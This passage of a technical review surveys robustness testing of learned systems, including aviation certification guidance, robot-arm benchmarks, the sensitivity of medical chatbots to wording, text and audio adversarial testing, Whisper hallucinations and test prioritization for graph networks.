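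Until binding rules are available, companies can use EASA's concept paper to prepare for approval. One of the worked examples in Issue 02 is an automatic taxiing system from Boeing. The proposed Issue 03 adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and "advanced automation", in which people may have little or no chance to intervene during operation. An aircraft that taxied with nobody supervising it would probably count as advanced automation.

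The industry standard is also late. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* now lists the standard as a draft with a target of December 31, 2026. Reports with examples and supporting information are due in June 2027, along with a report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. In the United States, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) reviews methods for verifying learned systems and acknowledges uncertainty about how to certify them.

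EASA suggests that authorities ask whether a company's evidence covers normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions. For a system like VerticalCAS, a company could answer with a table of combinations and a set of proofs. For a camera-based system, the company's answer would have to be less direct, because the ODD can list visibility and sun angle but not everything that might appear in the image.

### Robot arms

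Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and output movements for a robot arm. Their inputs are far larger than TaxiNet's. OpenVLA, a public model from 2024, has about seven billion parameters, roughly 50 times as many as the largest network in the verification contest. Researchers therefore test these models by changing the scene and counting how often the robot still completes its task.

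LIBERO is a popular set of simulated household tasks on which many models succeed more than 90% of the time. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes seven aspects of these tasks: the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the lighting, the background, the layout of the objects, the image noise and the wording of the instruction. The table gives the success rates of two well-known models.

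| Model | Original tasks | Moved camera | New starting pose | Changed lighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 56% | 32% | 89% |
| π0 | 94% | 14% | 6% | 85% |

Lighting changes most of the pixels but leaves every object in the same place in the image. Moving the camera changes where objects appear, which affects an arm more if it has learned to link places in the image with movements. If a camera 1 metre from a cup turns by 5 degrees, the cup appears to move by almost 9 centimetres. The gripper in these tests opens to about 8 centimetres, so a model that did not correct for the turn would miss the cup. Many models also use a second camera on the wrist, which may help the arm correct its course.

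The starting pose is harder to explain by geometry, since the cup and the main camera stay where they were. A likely cause is that these models learn by imitating demonstrations. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, analysed what happens when an imitator makes a mistake and reaches a situation that no demonstration covered. Suppose it errs with probability ε at each step of a familiar path, and in the worst case errs at every step after leaving that path. Over T steps, the expected number of errors is then up to about

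ε · T² / 2

With ε = 0.001 and T = 200, this gives 20 errors, compared with 0.2 if the imitator could always recover. If the starting pose is unfamiliar, the arm is off the familiar path from the beginning.

Fei and colleagues also trained OpenVLA-OFT on more varied demonstrations. This raised its success rate with a moved camera to 93%, but its success rate from new starting poses stayed at about 30%.

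The models coped comparatively well with reworded instructions, but further tests showed that they often ignored the instruction. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025) found that models' outputs stayed the same even when the instruction was meaningless text. Some models also made the same grasping movement after the researchers replaced the target with an unrelated object. Success rates fell from over 90% to zero under the hardest combination of changes. A model that has memorised a movement will pass any test in which the wording changes but the correct movement does not. Testers therefore also need pairs of instructions that require different actions in the same scene.

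All these results come from simulation, but tests on real robots have shown similar patterns. In *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023) found that a new camera position was the hardest change for a real robot and a new background the easiest. In *THE COLOSSEUM*, Pumacay, Singh and colleagues (2024) compared the effects of similar changes in simulation and in the real world and found a moderate correlation (R² = 0.614). A simulator can therefore help engineers decide which conditions to test first on a real arm, but its success rates are a poor substitute for those measured on the arm itself.

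The two studies report different results for combined changes, but the results may be compatible. Xie and colleagues found that most pairs of changes did not make each other's effects worse, which would make it reasonable to test changes one at a time. In *THE COLOSSEUM*, single changes lowered success rates by 30% to 50%, and several at once lowered them by at least 75%. Changes could cause a drop that large without interacting, since three independent changes that each cut the success rate by 40% would leave 0.6³, or about 22%, of the original rate. Testing the changes in pairs could show whether they interact.

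The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better. Success rates are also a poor measure of safety. An arm may complete its task but knock a glass off the table on the way, or fail harmlessly by stopping short of a cup. To find unsafe corner cases, testers would need to record collisions and excessive force as well as whether the arm completed the task.

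## Language and speech models: small changes of wording and sound

Some robot models ignored their instructions even when the wording mattered, whereas chatbots can react to wording that should make no difference. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots helped people in Britain assess medical scenarios. Two participants described the same emergency, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. The chatbot correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. The study took place in 2024 with models of that time.

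### What counts as a small change in text

A photograph can become brighter by an amount too small to see. Text has no equivalent, because the smallest possible edit adds, removes or replaces a whole character. Suppose someone who hurt their back yesterday writes to a chatbot:

| Message | Characters changed | Should the advice change? |
|---|---|---|
| I can now feel my left leg | None | – |
| I can now feal my left leg | 1 | No |
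| I can not feel my left leg | 1 | Yes |
| The feeling in my left leg has come back | Most | No |

The misspelling and the reversal are equally small changes by edit distance, which counts single-character edits. The full rewording is a much larger change but keeps the same meaning.

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token as a list of numbers. The distance between two lists is another possible measure of the size of a wording change. But words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar lists, so "hot" may be close to "cold".

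These lists do make it possible to borrow gradient attacks from vision. If e_old is a token's list and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to it, replacing the token changes the loss by about

(e_new − e_old) · g

Ebrahimi and colleagues used this kind of estimate in HotFlip, a 2018 attack on text classifiers. The estimate is less reliable for text than for pixels, because there are no intermediate steps between one token and another, such as "now" and "not".

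One advantage of text for testers is that a computer can try every way of replacing one letter in a short message. A message of 600 letters has only 15,000 versions with exactly one letter replaced (600 × 25), but about 112 million with two replaced. Someone still has to judge which versions have the same correct answer. Ouyang and colleagues' 2021 definition of a corner case assumes that the answer stays the same, but in text, replacing a single letter can change it.

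### Typos and tone in patients' messages

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested whether supposedly harmless edits change the medical advice that language models give. They used 61 records of invented cancer patients, each with a question from the patient, and 147 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for help. They left out conditions that depend on the patient's sex. They tested GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a medical model.

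The researchers made nine edited versions of each message. They used simple rules to add typos at 3% of positions, add extra spaces at 1.5%, change the capitals, or turn full stops into exclamation marks. They used the smaller Llama model to swap or remove the patient's gender, or to make the message sound uncertain or more colourful.

Each model answered every version three times. The smaller Llama model extracted three yes-or-no recommendations from each answer: whether to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test, referral or similar resource. A model's advice can vary even when the message stays the same, so the researchers measured each effect relative to the variation between repeated answers to the original. The table shows the increase for self-care advice, in percentage points, averaged over the models and datasets. The last column covers only messages with clinicians'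 answers.

| Edit | Advice changed | Changed towards less care | Wrongly changed towards less care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 3.6 | 2.9 |

Advice about visits and tests changed less. Extra spaces changed it by less than one point, while colourful language changed advice about visits by 5.4 points and advice about tests by 6.9. Overall accuracy did not change, presumably because some wrong answers became right. An engineer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed the patients who were now wrongly advised to stay at home.

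In a separate test, the models diagnosed patients from written cases or simulated conversations. Each type of edit lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points. Oddly, capital letters, typos and a swapped gender all had about the same effect, so something common to all the edited versions may explain part of the drop.

Some edits may not have been harmless. The published example of extra spaces also contains the stray word "male" twice, in a message from a woman. If the models received many messages like this, the effect of the spaces alone is uncertain, and so is the finding that this edit caused about 7% more errors for women than for men. The example of uncertain language changes "I've developed a rash" to "I think I've developed a rash", and a doctor might reasonably take that doubt into account.

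### Doctors as a check on the edits

If an edit changes doctors' advice as well as a model's, it may have altered something medically relevant. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, therefore asked four models and 36 medical students the same three questions about 800 texts. The models' answers changed more than the students' after edits to gender and style. The students' answers changed more when AI had turned a case into a conversation or a summary, which can hide clinical details. No student saw two versions of one case, so differences between students should have made their answers look less stable than they were.

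*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models and used ten physicians instead of students. It counted the majority answer of three physicians to the original case as correct. GPT-4o matched that answer 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). Colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, had the lowest accuracy on unedited messages but never lost more than 3.6 points, so a model's accuracy on unedited messages poorly predicts how much it loses on edited ones.

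The researchers then kept only the cases where the physicians' majority answer did not change after the edit. The table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, over two gender edits and two tone edits.

| Who answered | Average | Test or referral | Visit | Self-care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 | +1.4 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 | +0.1 | −0.2 | −3.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.5 | −4.6 |
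| GPT-4o | −3.6 | −2.6 | −6.0 | −2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 | −15.6 | −16.3 | −6.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 | −19.5 | −12.5 | −0.7 |

The physicians' row is close to zero largely because the selection removed cases in which their majority answer changed. The table is therefore weak evidence that physicians are more consistent than models. It is much better evidence that unfair edits did not cause all of the models' errors, although an edit can change a case's meaning without changing a yes-or-no answer.

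Most of the models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and edits often made this worse. The 2025 study highlighted changes towards less care, but its measures of harm counted only those changes, so the two results are compatible.

### Have stronger models narrowed the gap?

In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are both newer than GPT-4o (2024). They gave each model summaries of clinical trials and asked either whether a treatment works or whether it does not work. Both questions used the same trials, so the conclusion should have been the same. Another model classified each answer by its conclusion.

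When the researchers asked the positive question twice, the two conclusions agreed 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% when they asked one positive and one negative question. Changing the wording therefore added about 4 percentage points of disagreement to the 24 that occurred without any change. It added almost 8 in longer conversations, in which the user kept pressing one view.

Whether the wording was technical or plain made no significant difference, perhaps because the model had the same documents in both cases. Everyday language may cause more problems without such documents. Zhao and Yang (2026) warn in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* that models may misinterpret clinical details that patients describe informally.

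Disagreement between repeated answers can help to find near-boundary corner cases. If a model recommends a visit with probability p, two independent answers to the same message disagree with probability

2p(1 − p)

This is 0.5 when p is 0.5, and 0.095 when p is 0.95. It equals the DeepGini score for two classes, so a tester can estimate that score by asking the same question many times, even if the company doesn't reveal the model's probabilities.

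Small changes seem to matter most when a case is near the boundary between two answers. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. In half the cases, two neighbouring levels of urgency were both reasonable. Adding a remark in which family or friends played down the symptoms raised the share of changed recommendations in these cases from 3.3% to 13.3%, though 30 of the 32 changed recommendations were still medically acceptable. The remark had no significant effect in the clear cases.

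A more worrying change involved a patient who had thought about taking an overdose. A banner offering crisis help appeared for all 16 versions that described only symptoms, but for none of the 16 that also included normal laboratory results, even though those results did not make the patient any safer. Adding true information can therefore be more dangerous than a typo.

The format of a test also affects its results. ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 52% of its answers to emergencies, in a test where it had to choose one of four letters and could not ask questions. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) criticises this exam-style format and compares it with natural messages containing the same information. In *Green Shielding* (2026), changes of tone affected medical answers less than changes of content and format did. Hiding the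 answer options lowered accuracy by 22.2% on one set of exam questions.

Newer models can still be more accurate overall. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* (2026), ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4.7% of its answers about respiratory scenarios. This figure doesn't measure the effect of rewording. The studies also differ too much in their edits and measures to show whether the gap has narrowed since 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 are newer than those tested for rewording here. The evidence does show that models were still sensitive to wording as of GPT-5.1.

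### Searching for corner cases in text

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues introduced CheckList, an influential method that adapts ideas from software testing to organise the search. The tester fills in a table whose rows are abilities, such as handling negation, names or typos, and whose columns are three types of test. The examples below come from tests of a commercial model that judged whether a text was positive or negative.

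| Type of test | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality: a simple input with a known answer | A sentence that declines to recommend the food should count as negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance: an edit that should not change the answer | Replacing Chicago with Dallas in a message to an airline | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation: an edit that should push the answer one way | Adding an insult to a complaint should not make it more positive | 34.6% |

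Invariance and directional tests are metamorphic relations, like DeepTest's rule that rain should not change the steering angle, so they work on unlabelled text. Templates can turn one idea into hundreds of tests. In a user study, participants who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as those who did not. The table can represent many kinds of failure, but only for abilities that someone thought to list. Its failure rates also depend on the templates and may differ from those in ordinary use.

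Automatic rewording searches more widely. A program replaces words with likely synonyms, or has a language model paraphrase the text, and keeps the versions that change the output. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) examined two leading synonym attacks and found that they often changed the text's meaning and that 38% of the changes introduced grammatical errors. When the researchers tightened the rules to preserve meaning and grammar, the attacks' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. Many of the apparent corner cases were unfair tests, like the altered 5s that had become other digits.

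Surprise adequacy, which researchers had tried mainly on images, also works on text. In *Quality Assurance of A GPT-based Sentiment Analysis System* (2023), Ouyang, Nguyen-Son and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to classify Amazon reviews, which reached 94.9% accuracy. They then used CheckList's software to add typos to the reviews. One typo changed the model's answer for 7.0% of reviews, and five typos changed it for 10.7%. Short reviews were more vulnerable, probably because each word carries more of the meaning.

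They then tested how well surprise scores detected the reviews whose answers had changed. Across all numbers of typos, the AUC was 0.968 with the original score and 0.971 with averages over the ten nearest reviews. Using the centre of each class lowered the AUC to 0.928, although class centres had worked well for the metal castings.

These high scores may partly reflect how the researchers calculated them. They may have taken each review's class from its original label, which a deployed system would not have. If so, a review that the model had moved to the other class would score high almost automatically. The researchers also did not compare surprise with a plain confidence score.

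### Speech systems that invent text

Sound is closer to images than to text, because each number in a recording can change slightly. Thirty seconds at 16,000 measurements a second gives 480,000 numbers, so here too, many small changes in the same direction can add up to a large effect. In *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2018), Carlini and Wagner altered recordings so slightly that the new version was over 99.9% similar to the old, yet Mozilla's DeepSpeech transcribed it as any phrase they chose.

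Pauses in speech can cause transcription errors without an attacker. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke, Choi and colleagues tested OpenAI's transcription system Whisper on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often makes speech slow and halting. Roughly 1% of the 2023 transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The researchers judged 38% of these invented passages explicitly harmful, for example because they added violence or made false claims about people. Invented passages were more common for speakers whose recordings had a larger share of time without speech.

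Whisper probably adds words during pauses because it predicts each piece of text from both the sound and the text so far. A pause provides little evidence from sound, so the system may continue with words that merely fit the earlier text. Lengthening a pause doesn't change the correct transcript, so testers can use longer pauses as an invariance test, which checks that the output stays the same.

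As with video frames, a 1% error rate per clip makes an error likely over a long recording. If the errors were independent, a consultation of 90 clips would have about a 60% chance of containing some invented text. The real figure will depend on the speaker and the recording. A reader may not notice an invented sentence, because it is usually fluent.

Later work has reduced the problem for recordings without speech. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) found that three of the 20 attention heads (units that select which information to combine) in part of a newer Whisper model accounted for over 75% of the cases of invented text on a set of city noises. Retraining those three heads on recordings without speech cut these cases by more than 80% and raised the error rate on ordinary speech by less than 0.1 percentage points. The result is promising for noise, but it doesn't show how often the retrained model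 would invent text during pauses in a conversation.

### Ranking tests in a network of linked items

Most methods of test input prioritization treat each input separately, as if it were one photograph in a pile. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Efficient Testing of Graph Neural Networks via Test Input Prioritization*, adapted the idea to graphs, in which items have links between them. For example, a graph neural network can predict a scientific paper's field from its own features and from those of papers linked to it by citations. At each layer, the network computes

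H_next = σ(Â · H · W)

where H holds the numbers that describe every item, Â combines each item's numbers with its neighbours', W holds the learned weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function.

An error about one paper can therefore come from its neighbours. Suppose a paper has an uncertainty score of 0.2, but its four neighbours each score 0.8. The paper would rank near the bottom by its own score, but much higher by the average of all five scores, which is 0.68.

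The GraphRank method combines several such signals. Some come from the model being tested, including DeepGini and the uncertainty of its average output when random parts of the network are switched off. Others, such as an item's number of links and the output of a separate network that ignores the links, don't depend on that model. GraphRank averages these signals over neighbours, and a small classifier learns to predict which items the model gets wrong. People label the highest-ranked items in several rounds, and the classifier learns from each round.

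In an example where only three items could be labelled, ranking by the model's uncertainty alone found one error. Adding either the independent signal or the neighbours' scores found a second. Yang and colleagues report that GraphRank also clearly outperformed earlier methods on large and small graphs, including some in which linked items tend to differ. But learning from errors already found may favour errors of the same kind. An engineer who wants every kind of failure represented would need to reserve some labels for items the classifier ranks low.
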